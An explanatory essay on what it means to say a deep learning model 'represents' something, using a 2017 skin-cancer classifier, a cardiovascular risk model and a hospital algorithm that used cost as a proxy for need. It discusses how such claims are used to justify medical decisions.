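# What deep learning models represent, and how claims about it are used to justify automated decisions

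## What it means to say that a model represents something

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting a large, many-layered mathematical function to examples. The fitted function is called a deep learning model, or deep neural network. People who build or rely on these models often say that a model "has learned" a disease, "detects" a risk, or "encodes" a concept. Each of these is a representational claim, a statement that the model, or some part of it, stands for something in the world. The model's target is the thing people want to draw conclusions about, such as a mole on a patient's arm. The domain is the wider field of facts that the target belongs to, in this case skin disease.

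Claims about what a model represents matter because people use them to justify decisions. A doctor who skips a biopsy because a model gave a low score needs reason to think the score is about the mole. But "the model represents melanoma" can mean almost nothing or a great deal, and the evidence needed depends on which is meant.

### How a deep network works

A network takes in a list of numbers, for example the colour values of a photograph's pixels, and passes it through a series of layers. In the simplest design each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds adjustable offsets, and applies a simple nonlinear function:

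$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and offsets of layer $k$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers $h_k$ are the layer's activations, also called the network's internal states. A classifier turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities, one for each category. Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each convolutional layer produces "feature maps", grids of numbers that show where some local pattern occurs.

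Training chooses the weights. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output, with $\theta$ for all the weights and offsets together, and suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ scores how far an output lies from its label, and training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average score small:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

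The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the average error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, grants that, seen one way, a network is just a function with parameters and a procedure for fitting them, and then asks what could make such a thing special in science. In a medical classifier, the formula for the average error contains photographs and labels but no term for cells, tumours or the edges of moles.

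### The skin-lesion classifier of 2017

A well-documented example is the skin cancer classifier in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017). It is small by the standards of 2026 and does one job, which makes it easier to see what claims about it mean. The team started with Inception v3, a Google network that already sorted photographs into 1,000 categories of object, and retrained all its layers on 129,450 clinical images covering 2,032 skin diseases. Dermatologists had arranged the diseases in a tree, which an algorithm divided into 757 classes for training. The network gives a probability for each class. To get the probability of a broader category, such as melanoma, the team added up the probabilities of the classes beneath it in the tree. Training used only pixels and disease labels, with no programmed rules about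 colour or shape.

The main test used images of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. One task was to tell keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, from harmless growths called seborrheic keratoses. The other was to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, which the team tested once with ordinary photographs and once with images from a dermatoscope, an instrument for examining skin. The three sets contained 135, 130 and 111 images, respectively. Between 21 and 25 board-certified dermatologists reviewed each set and decided for every image whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient.

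The network gives a probability of malignancy, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a lesion counts as malignant. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions caught) and reduce specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly cleared). Plotting the two measures at every threshold gives a curve. Most of the dermatologists fell below the curve, so for each of them some threshold would have let the network do better on both measures. The area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was above 0.91 in every case.

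The network did less well on broader questions. It was 55.4% accurate at sorting lesions into nine groups of disease, compared with 53.3% and 55.0% for two dermatologists. Esteva and colleagues called this comparison inconclusive because many of the labels were dermatologists' opinions without a biopsy. They also wrote that the system needed testing in a real clinic, and that dermatologists base a diagnosis on more than how one lesion looks.

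### Two senses of "represents"

Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that discussions of deep learning conflate functional and relational conceptions of representation.

A functional representation is an internal state that carries information and affects what the system does. In a standard example from neuroscience, cells in a brain area called MT respond to the direction of motion, and when experimenters intervene on MT in a monkey judging the direction of moving dots, the monkey's judgements change. A layer of the skin classifier would contain a functional representation of lesion colour if its activations varied with colour and if changing them changed the diagnosis.

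A relational representation is a model, or part of one, that stands for a target so that people can learn about the target from it. A map represents a town in this way because someone can study it and form true beliefs about the streets. Nothing inside the map has to guide any behaviour. The skin classifier would be a relational representation if a researcher could study its behaviour and form true beliefs about skin disease as a result.

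Explanations of a model divide in a similar way. A model-directed interpretation explains how the model reaches its outputs, while a world-directed interpretation is an account of the target inferred from the model. Esteva and colleagues made saliency maps, heat maps showing which pixels in a photograph most influence the network, and found the influence concentrated on the lesion, with little on the healthy skin around it. These maps can prompt the model-directed interpretation that the classifier's output depends mainly on the lesion's pixels. One can check this by altering pixels and observing the output. The maps can also prompt the world-directed interpretation that the signs of malignancy lie in the lesion and the surrounding skin has none, but checking this requires examining skin.

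### Four claims about one classifier

People could say any of the following about the 2017 classifier, and might use the word "represents" each time:

1. Its output stands for a diagnosis.
2. The whole network is a usable stand-in for skin disease.
3. An internal state carries information about irregular borders, and the network uses it.
4. That internal state shows how the disease works.

The claims are ordered by how much a speaker would have to show to support them, but a later claim does not imply the earlier ones. A network too inaccurate for any clinic could still have a state that tracks borders and use it. A network could also be an excellent stand-in for skin disease without having any such state.

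The output stands for a diagnosis because the engineers assigned each output position to a class of disease, and training pushed the number in that position up for photographs with the matching label. A value of 0.9 for melanoma is therefore about melanoma even if it is inaccurate, just as a bad thermometer's reading is still about temperature. Because the number stands for a diagnosis and is not just the result of a calculation, it can be wrong, and a biopsy can show that it was.

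Calling the whole network a stand-in for skin disease adds the claim that it is reliable enough to support conclusions about skin disease. Someone who accepts this claim may study the classifier's mistakes to learn about the diseases. For example, the classifier often confuses benign and malignant lesions of the mole family, and so did the two dermatologists who took the same nine-way test, so one might infer that the two kinds look alike. The biopsy-based results do support this kind of reasoning, but over a narrower range than "skin disease" suggests. In those tests the team already knew whether a lesion belonged to the mole family or the epidermal one and counted only the outputs for that family, so inflamed skin was never a possible answer. The test images also came from high-quality collections, and the team had removed blurry and distant shots. The evidence supports calling the network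 "a stand-in for the difference between melanomas and moles in good photographs" much better than it supports calling it a stand-in for skin disease.

Philosophers of science dispute whether networks stand in for anything at all, partly because they disagree on whether a representation must resemble its target or need only support inferences about it. Duede thinks networks do. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles tie that model to the target, and the model and principles together support reliable prediction. He thinks current systems often meet these conditions. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that ordinary practice with networks leaves out the interpretive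 work by which scientists make a model represent something.

Unlike the earlier claim, which was about the whole network and used the relational sense of "represents", the claim about irregular borders is about part of the network, with "represents" meant in the functional sense. Irregular borders are one of the signs of melanoma in dermatologists' ABCD checklist, so it would be reassuring to find that the classifier represents them. For the claim to be true, that part of the network must contain information about the border, and the information must affect the output. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, insist on keeping these conditions separate, since a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on behaviour. Researchers test for the information by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the activations,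 and they test for the effect by changing the state and measuring the output.

Esteva and colleagues did neither for borders. The nearest evidence comes from a different, weaker network. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*, Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues (2018) trained a small classifier on 12,838 dermatoscope images (its area under the curve was 0.75) and inspected its feature maps by eye. One map was highly active along the bottom edge of lesions and another along the left edge. This is suggestive, but activity along an edge shows where the edge is, not necessarily whether it is ragged. Other maps responded to hair, to gel on the skin, and to the rulers in some photographs. Van Molle and colleagues noted that they had shown no causal relation between any of these maps and the output.

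We also can't safely assume that a good classifier has picked up the sign somewhere. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), the designers trained a network to score the checklist's signs directly. It did well on asymmetry, colour and diameter, but its score for border irregularity stayed near zero as the other three rose. The designers attributed this to noisy or insufficient labels. Reliable labels are hard to get because doctors themselves often disagree about whether a given concept is present, as noted in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), which looks for dermatologists' concepts inside a trained classifier.

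Suppose some state in the classifier both tracks ragged borders and drives the diagnosis. Saying that this state shows how the disease works is a further claim, which applies the relational sense to a single part of the model. It requires that ragged borders belong to the disease process and that one can learn this from the network. Neither follows from the functional claim. If most photographs of malignant lesions in a training set happened to include a ruler, a network could develop a state that tracks rulers and drives its diagnoses. The functional claim would then be true of rulers, but nobody would conclude that rulers play a part in melanoma. People are readier to draw that conclusion about borders because they already know from medicine that borders matter.

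Even sympathetic writers do not make this last claim. Freeborn holds that the understanding he credits to networks falls short of the scientific ideal because it does not correspond symbolically to the target, does not explicitly reduce the target to simpler parts, and unifies only weakly. Duede sees no good reason in general to believe that networks contain separate local parts that each stand for some aspect of the target.

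### Why the word invites a slide

In machine learning, an internal state doesn't have to do much to count as a "representation". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point to a canonical definition of deep learning as a set of "representation-learning methods", where a representation is an internal encoding that the model can operate on. Baker and colleagues describe the loosest usage, in which any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. In that sense, the skin classifier represents melanoma if its activations vary with melanoma. Esteva and colleagues took the 2,048 numbers that the last hidden layer produces for each image, reduced them to two dimensions, and found that images of the same disease tended to cluster. Their caption calls the plot the network's "internal representation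 of four important disease classes". An engineer will read that correctly, but a physician could easily take it to mean that the network contains something like a concept of each disease.

The loose sense also leaves no room for a state to be wrong. Landau and Keren recount how the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this problem for minds. Suppose a horse in bad light triggers the same brain state as a dog. We could say that the state means "dog" and is wrong, but we could also say that it means "dog, or horse in bad light" and is correct. The same problem arises for a feature map that responds both to ragged borders and to hairs lying across a mole's smooth border. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the map misrepresents the hairy mole. One popular answer is that a state's content depends on its role in the system, so identifying that content requires evidence of how the system uses the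 state.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which interpretability researchers use it sometimes for something inside a network and sometimes for something in the world, occasionally within one paper. It recommends the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal thing that does the representing, and its content, the thing represented. Without that distinction, someone can write "the border feature drives the diagnosis" about a grid of numbers and later treat it as a claim about skin.

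Specialists also move from the engineering sense of "representation" to claims about what a model's states are about. Landau and Keren's main example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues, who put it forward in 2024, cited evidence that larger and better models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar to which, even across different designs and kinds of data. They concluded that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren accept the engineering use of the word, but they object that agreement between two models about similarity does not establish what either model's states are about. They also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that bigger models offer more chances for accidental agreement. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, but a more modest,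 local agreement remained.

The stronger claims may still be true. A network may well contain states that track real signs of disease, and scientists may learn from them. But people use "represents" for several different claims, so a listener may act on one the speaker has no evidence for, without noticing the difference.

### Accountability and value alignment

People are accountable for a decision when they can give reasons for it, let others contest those reasons, and correct the decision. If a dermatologist tells a patient that the network "found no irregular border", nobody can properly contest that reason unless there is evidence that the network has an internal state that represents irregular borders and uses it.

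Value alignment means that the goal people set for a system agrees with the values of the people it serves or affects. Researchers trained the 2017 classifier to have a low average error on labelled photographs, but a patient may fear a missed melanoma far more than an unnecessary biopsy.

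## How claims about representation are used to justify decisions

Suppose a doctor photographs a mole on a patient's arm and runs the picture through a classifier like the one from 2017. The network gives melanoma a probability of 0.8, and a saliency map is brightest along the mole's lower edge. The doctor refers the patient for a biopsy and writes in the notes that the network detected an irregular border. When the patient asks why she needs a biopsy, the doctor cites the irregular border.

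That answer depends on several representational claims. In full, the argument behind it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The output stands for the matter the doctor has to decide.
2. The network is a sound stand-in for the domain, skin disease.
3. The network's internal states stand for features that count as reasons, such as an irregular border.
4. The explanation, in this case the saliency map, reads those states correctly.
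5. So the decision rests on those reasons, and someone can answer for it.

Premise 1 is nearly true here. The output is a probability of melanoma, but the doctor's decision whether to cut also depends on how much worse a missed melanoma would be than a needless scar. In other cases, the output is further from what the decision requires. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* discusses a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Patients with asthma recover more often because doctors treat them more aggressively, not because asthma protects them. The output represents the chance of recovery under the usual care, so a hospital that used it to decide who needs care would send the wrong people home. When premise 1 is false, even a perfectly accurate output doesn't provide the information the decision requires.

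If premise 2 is false, the score is still about melanoma but gives the doctor little reason to believe anything about this mole. For instance, the 2017 tests would not be a reason to trust the score for a blurred picture of inflamed skin.

If premise 3 is false, the referral may still be good. The network may respond to a mixture of colour and texture that dermatologists have no name for but that reliably correlates with melanoma. But the entry in the notes would be wrong, because the border did not influence the referral.

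If premise 4 is false, the network may use a good sign of melanoma while the doctor names a different one. A bright band along the lower edge could come from a ragged outline, but also from a dark rim or a hair. If a second doctor examines the mole and finds the border smooth, she would reasonably conclude that the referral was a mistake, even though the score did not depend on the border's shape.

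Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. A state inside a network becomes someone's reason only when a person considers it and could have decided otherwise. If the clinic automatically books a biopsy for every score above 0.5, there may be no one who can answer for the referral, even if the network is using a reliable sign of melanoma.

### Justification by reliability

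The doctor's original answer was justification by reasons. She could also defend the referral without mentioning the border, by saying that in tests most moles with a score this high turned out to be melanomas. This is justification by reliability, and it doesn't depend on premise 3 or premise 4.

Some philosophers think that measured accuracy should come first in medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) disagree in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They report the charge that prioritizing interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice" because it is likely to reduce accuracy.

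People who defend relying on accuracy point out that much of medicine works without a known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

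On this view, a dermatologist also relies on learned associations that nobody can inspect, so it is sensible to judge both the dermatologist and the network by how often they are right. Regulators would approve a classifier for a specified task, as they approve a drug for a specified condition, after a trial that compares it with current practice and measures what happens to patients. Someone who holds this view therefore accepts premise 1, but accepts premise 2 only for the cases on which the system has been tested.

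Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a more formal basis, which they call computational reliabilism. Doctors are justified in believing a system's results when the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. The definition comes from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

$$P(T \mid R) > P(T \mid L)$$

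Here $T$ means that the next set of results is trustworthy, $R$ that a reliable system produces it, and $L$ that the earlier results came from an unreliable process that was right by luck. The inequality is a weak requirement, since it does not specify how often a reliable system has to be right. The justification depends mostly on four indicators of reliability. Developers check the program against known solutions and experimental data, which for a skin classifier would mean biopsies. They also vary the model to see whether a result is an artefact of it. The other two indicators are the system's history of successes and failures in use and the judgement of experts.

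Durán and Jongsma also argue against premise 4. They imagine a second program that explains a skin-cancer classifier by relating a mole's size, shape and colour to the diagnosis. To believe the explanation, a doctor needs some reason to think that the second program describes the classifier correctly, but she has only an appealing picture. In their view, transparency only moves the problem from the classifier to the program that explains it. They are right that an explanation needs evidence of its own, but experiments on a network can supply some. Later in the article, they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. This seems to conflict with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

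They do not think a trustworthy result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. A reliable melanoma score leaves the same kind of choice open.

### A mole unlike the test images

A measured success rate belongs to a system together with the cases on which someone measured it. This is so even if the network handles every photograph equally well, because the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is. With $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $p$ for the share of moles that are melanomas, the share of positive results that are correct is

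$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Suppose a network detects melanoma with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. In a specialist clinic where 30% of the moles are melanomas, about 79% of its positive results are correct. In a general practice where 2% are melanomas, about 16% of the positive results from the same network at the same threshold are correct.

Usually the photographs or the patients differ too. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

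Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone cannot justify belief in a network's reliability. Developers normally test a network on examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on such a test but behave very differently in use. Many domains, which may well include skin disease, also have so many kinds of rare case that even a large test set will miss most of them.

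Defenders of the reliability route can reply that developers should test on data from many places, find the conditions under which accuracy breaks down, and repeat the checks as clinics change. This would help greatly with foreseeable differences, such as a new camera or an older population. But Duede argues that with an opaque network, nobody knows in advance which differences matter. A doctor who sees that a mole is unusual can set the score aside, but a mole may look ordinary to her and still be unusual in a way that affects only the network, in which case she has no warning that the score may be unreliable.

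### Neither an instrument nor an expert

People rely on many things they cannot explain, so perhaps a doctor can trust a neural network as she trusts a scanner or a colleague. Durán and Jongsma compare networks to scanners, pointing out that doctors are responsible for their use of MRI machines even though they don't fully understand them. Duede, writing about scientists, thinks neither comparison works.

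Some instruments are reliable because of a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a measurable charge. People can use such instruments without understanding the process, as Galileo did when he improved his telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of refraction. Once they have found the conditions under which an instrument works, the physical process makes it reliable under those conditions. A network's output, by contrast, comes from a learned mathematical function. When a network classifies a photo of a mole, light from the mole causes the pixel values, but the output then depends on the weights that training happened to produce. Aspirin is more like the telescope than like the network, since a physical process in the body relieves the pain whether or not anyone understands it.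 That weakens the analogy between unexplained drugs and unexplained classifiers.

Other instruments are reliable because of theory. A physicist who simulates a double pendulum cannot check every step of the calculation, but she knows which equations the program solves, why its approximation works, and when it stops working. People know the arithmetic a deep network performs but not which principles, if any, the arithmetic implements, so they cannot say when those principles apply.

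Trust in experts has a different basis. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and others have reviewed the proof. Her trust is sound only because there is a proof and someone has examined it. Duede grants for the sake of argument that networks have reasons for their outputs, but nobody can examine those reasons, so trust in a network can't be justified in this way. Saliency maps don't provide the reasons, because they only estimate how the output would change if the input changed a little. A scientist assessing a colleague's claim can ask for the evidence and the reasoning, rather than guess at them from how the colleague would have answered a slightly different question.

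The contrast between models and experts is weaker in a clinic than in mathematics. If dermatologists often construct their stated reasons after reaching a diagnosis, they are also partly black boxes with good records. But a dermatologist can at least point to a lesion's border so that a colleague can look at it.

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out. He sees the most promise in methods that study a network by observation and experiment, as scientists study other things.

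### A patient who asks why

A doctor who relies on a network's success rate can truthfully tell a patient how often the network was right about moles with this score, what a biopsy involves, and what might happen without one. Durán and Jongsma think doctors need to be able to explain what the options mean for the patient, but not how the algorithm works. In their view, a system that offers only one treatment and gives the patient no say threatens her autonomy because it denies her a choice, and an intelligible algorithm could do the same.

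The patient may want to dispute the decision, however. Suppose she caught the mole on a bracelet last week and tore its edge. If the doctor's reason is an irregular border, the tear could explain it, and the doctor might wait for the skin to heal and look again. If the reason is the network's success rate, the tear matters only if somebody knows how the network scores injured moles. The patient can still ask whether the test images included moles like hers, or decide that she would rather watch the mole than have a scar, but she cannot show that the network has made a mistake about her.

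Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They too distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. Hatherley and colleagues argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. The torn mole suggests one reason, since a doctor who knows what a score depends on can tell when a fact about the patient should change it.

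### Models whose parts have stated meanings

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should instead design models they can interpret from the start, without a separate explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) disputes the idea that such models must be less accurate. It says it is unclear whether any high-stakes decision needs a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model that performs as well.

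PREDICT, a model of heart and circulatory disease, shows what such a model can offer. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it to estimate a person's risk of an event such as a heart attack or stroke within five years. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients, who had 15,386 such events between them. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, go through it part by part. It has 12 predictors, including age, smoking, blood pressure and diabetes, and three terms that let one predictor change the effect of another. The formula is

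$$\text{Risk} = 1 - S_0^{\exp(\eta)}, \qquad \eta = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Here $S_0$ is the chance that a person with average or reference values on every predictor has no event within five years. It is 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men. Each $x_i$ is a predictor, or a product of two predictors, measured from its reference value, and $\beta_i$ is its weight. $\exp(\beta_i)$ is a hazard ratio, the factor by which a one-unit increase in the predictor multiplies the rate of events.

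A man with the reference values therefore has a risk of about 2.5%. If he smokes, the hazard ratio of 1.66 raises his risk to about 4.1%. If he also has diabetes, which has a hazard ratio of 1.75 at average age, his risk is about 7.1%. If he asks why his risk is high, his doctor can tell him how much smoking and diabetes each raise it. If the record is wrong and he has never smoked, she can correct it, and the estimate will fall.

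In a model like this, premise 3 is true because the designers assigned each part its meaning, and anyone can check premise 4 by reading the weights, which is worth doing. Merry and colleagues drafted their explanation with generative AI tools and verified it by hand, yet it gives former smokers a 15–25% higher risk, while the hazard ratios beside it, 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, imply 8–9%. A reader can find that error without any special method, whereas a mistaken caption under a saliency map is much harder to catch.

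Premise 2 still needs separate evidence because, as Merry and colleagues stress, a model can be inherently explainable and wrong about the world. PREDICT predicts moderately well. Given one person who later has an event and one who does not, it ranks the first as higher risk about 73% of the time.

Even a correct reading of a weight can mislead. In PREDICT, people who take blood pressure medicine have hazard ratios of 1.40 (women) and 1.34 (men) because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at higher risk, not because it causes heart attacks. A patient who stopped taking the medicine because of the weight would be treating a model-directed interpretation as a world-directed one.

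To decide which models count as interpretable, Merry and colleagues propose a test in which someone must state what each part of a model does, state how the parts combine, and give evidence for both that the intended audience accepts. PREDICT passes this test. A regression with 10,000 predictors probably fails, even though each weight is easy to read, because "add up all 10,000" gives nobody an overall understanding. Dense networks fail at smaller sizes. One with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and a single output has 336 connections, which can be grouped in about $10^{101}$ ways, and its design doesn't show which groups do anything a person could describe. Merry and colleagues present the test as sufficient for explainability but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

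PREDICT also has an advantage over a skin classifier because its inputs are facts that doctors had already named and recorded. A photograph consists of pixels, so a designer who wants part of a skin classifier to represent "irregular border" has to build or train that part and then show that it works. Rudin does include computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes.

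### How faithful an explanation has to be

Many clinics will use a black box anyway, with a second model to explain it. The legal scholar and philosopher Boris Babic and his colleagues describe such an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the black box's outputs, while the opaque function "remains the basis for the AI/ML decisions" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). If premise 4 requires a faithful account of the opaque function, these explanations do not satisfy it.

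Zerilli thinks this is too demanding. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents who want to know whether the ban is justified ask for the two or three considerations that decided the vote, not for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli proposes holding automated decisions to the same standard. An explanation meant to justify a decision should be brief enough to understand. It should also let people predict the system's behaviour on other inputs much better than chance, and at least as well as human decision-makers' explanations let people predict those decision-makers' behaviour. Often it can be stated as a belief of the system, even if nothing inside the system corresponds exactly to that belief.

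His clearest example is a network that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by whether they contained snow. The description "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" drastically simplifies what the network computes, but it predicts the network's behaviour and is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

Under Zerilli's standard, the doctor may cite the irregular border if knowing about borders lets people predict how the network will score other moles. This is easier to test than premises 3 and 4, which it replaces. But a feature can predict the scores without affecting them. Zerilli considers a model of reoffending that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation that cited race might predict the scores well. He calls that explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, since it would expose a real pattern. Whether the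 model used race or criminal history matters to a prisoner who wants to appeal, because he can get an error in his criminal record corrected. Similarly, if most ragged moles are also dark, "irregular border" might predict the scores of a network that responds only to darkness. To find out, someone would have to test the explanation on moles that are ragged and pale, or smooth and dark.

Zerilli accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation, such as when a system malfunctions and has to be repaired, or when it relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. In the second case, a reviewer can know what the system relied on and still not know whether it was a good reason.

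Others have since defended the middle ground. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* holds that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and justify the decisions they make with it. It also holds that such explanations can make clinician and system more accurate together, which has to be tested in experiments on clinicians. In a 2025 review of the arguments for and against requiring explanations, Blackman and a co-author find a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. The distinction matters for the mole because a doctor who examines the border herself and finds it ragged can state and defend that reason for the biopsy, whatever the network responded to. If the network's score triggers the biopsy without anyone examining the mole, the only available reasons are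 the network's success rate and whatever people can establish about its internal states.

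## What a model's outputs stand for, and the value choices behind them

A clinic that orders biopsies based on a model's score relies heavily on the first premise of the justifying argument, that the output stands for what someone has to decide. This is nearly true for the mole classifier. In other systems, the output can differ greatly from what matters for the decision, even when it passes every accuracy test the developers set.

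### From the world to a number

A melanoma classifier is meant to predict whether a mole is a melanoma. A pathologist judges this by examining a slice of the mole's tissue under a microscope. Someone enters the finding in a database, and the entry becomes the label for a photograph of the mole. After training on such labeled photographs, the classifier gives each new photograph a score. The clinic compares the score with a threshold, and a doctor acts on the result.

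Information can be lost before training starts. Two pathologists may read the same slice of tissue differently. Doctors mostly biopsy moles that already look suspicious, so biopsy results provide little information about the ones that don't.

The recorded label can also depend on things other than the target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. The checklist attributes this to such entries marking people who use a lot of health care. Strokes enter the records only when a patient reaches a doctor, so a model trained on such records may partly predict who gets a diagnosis.

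### What the numbers denote

Duede argues that a network represents something because of how its input and output layers are used. The numbers in the input layer correspond to values in a data model, an organised record with entries such as "height in cm". Those values correspond to features of the target, such as a person's height, and people take the numbers to denote those features. The same holds for the output layer. A network therefore has a target and represents it, even if nobody can interpret the layers in between.

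This argument is hard to fault, but it establishes little. It requires only that people treat a model's outputs as standing for something and that the outputs line up with a record. That record is a column of labels, which corresponds to what people care about only if the labels are good. Biopsy results differ little from what people care about, but when the column holds a proxy label, a quantity recorded in place of the one that matters, the output stands for the proxy.

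Someone could object that what a number stands for depends on how people use it. On that view, a hospital that treats a predicted cost as a measure of need has an inaccurate representation of need, rather than an accurate representation of cost. On either view, testing the prediction against recorded costs shows only how well it matches cost, so the hospital needs separate evidence that cost matches need.

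### A health score that predicted cost

The best-documented proxy label comes from American hospitals. Many health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. They apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

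Ideally the software would find the patients whom the programme would help most, but that requires estimating how each person would fare with and without it. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The makers of one widely used algorithm then used future cost as a proxy for need, which was already a proxy for benefit.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Outside researchers rarely see how such algorithms work, but this team had the inputs, the scores and the label used in training. The inputs were a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following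 year.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme, and at that cut-off Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

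To estimate how this affected admission, the team simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

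The gap arose because spending on Black patients averaged $1,801 less a year than spending on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and long-standing distrust.

A simplified calculation shows how accurate predictions of cost then produce a gap in health. Let $N$ be a patient's need, measured in chronic conditions, and let $k_g$ be the average spending per condition in group $g$. A perfect predictor of cost gives the score

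$$R = k_g N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{R}{k_g}$$

If a health system spends $2,000 per condition on one group of patients and $1,500 on the other, a predicted cost of $6,000 corresponds to three conditions in the first group and four in the second. Predicting cost more accurately would not close this gap, because it exists even when the predictions are perfect.

Nobody has shown that the algorithm was a deep network, but the case still matters for deep learning because the label enters training through the loss function, whatever kind of model developers use. A deep network trained on the same label might predict spending more accurately, and it would then reproduce the differences in spending more closely too.

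### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models in the same way but with different labels. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-condition model.

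The patients whom the cost model put in its top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the chronic-condition model. Containing spending is one of the programmes' aims, and a hospital that mainly wants to do that could reasonably prefer the cost model. But the programmes mostly work by preventing health crises, and they increase some kinds of spending, such as on primary care. Choosing the label therefore meant deciding which of the programmes' purposes to prioritise.

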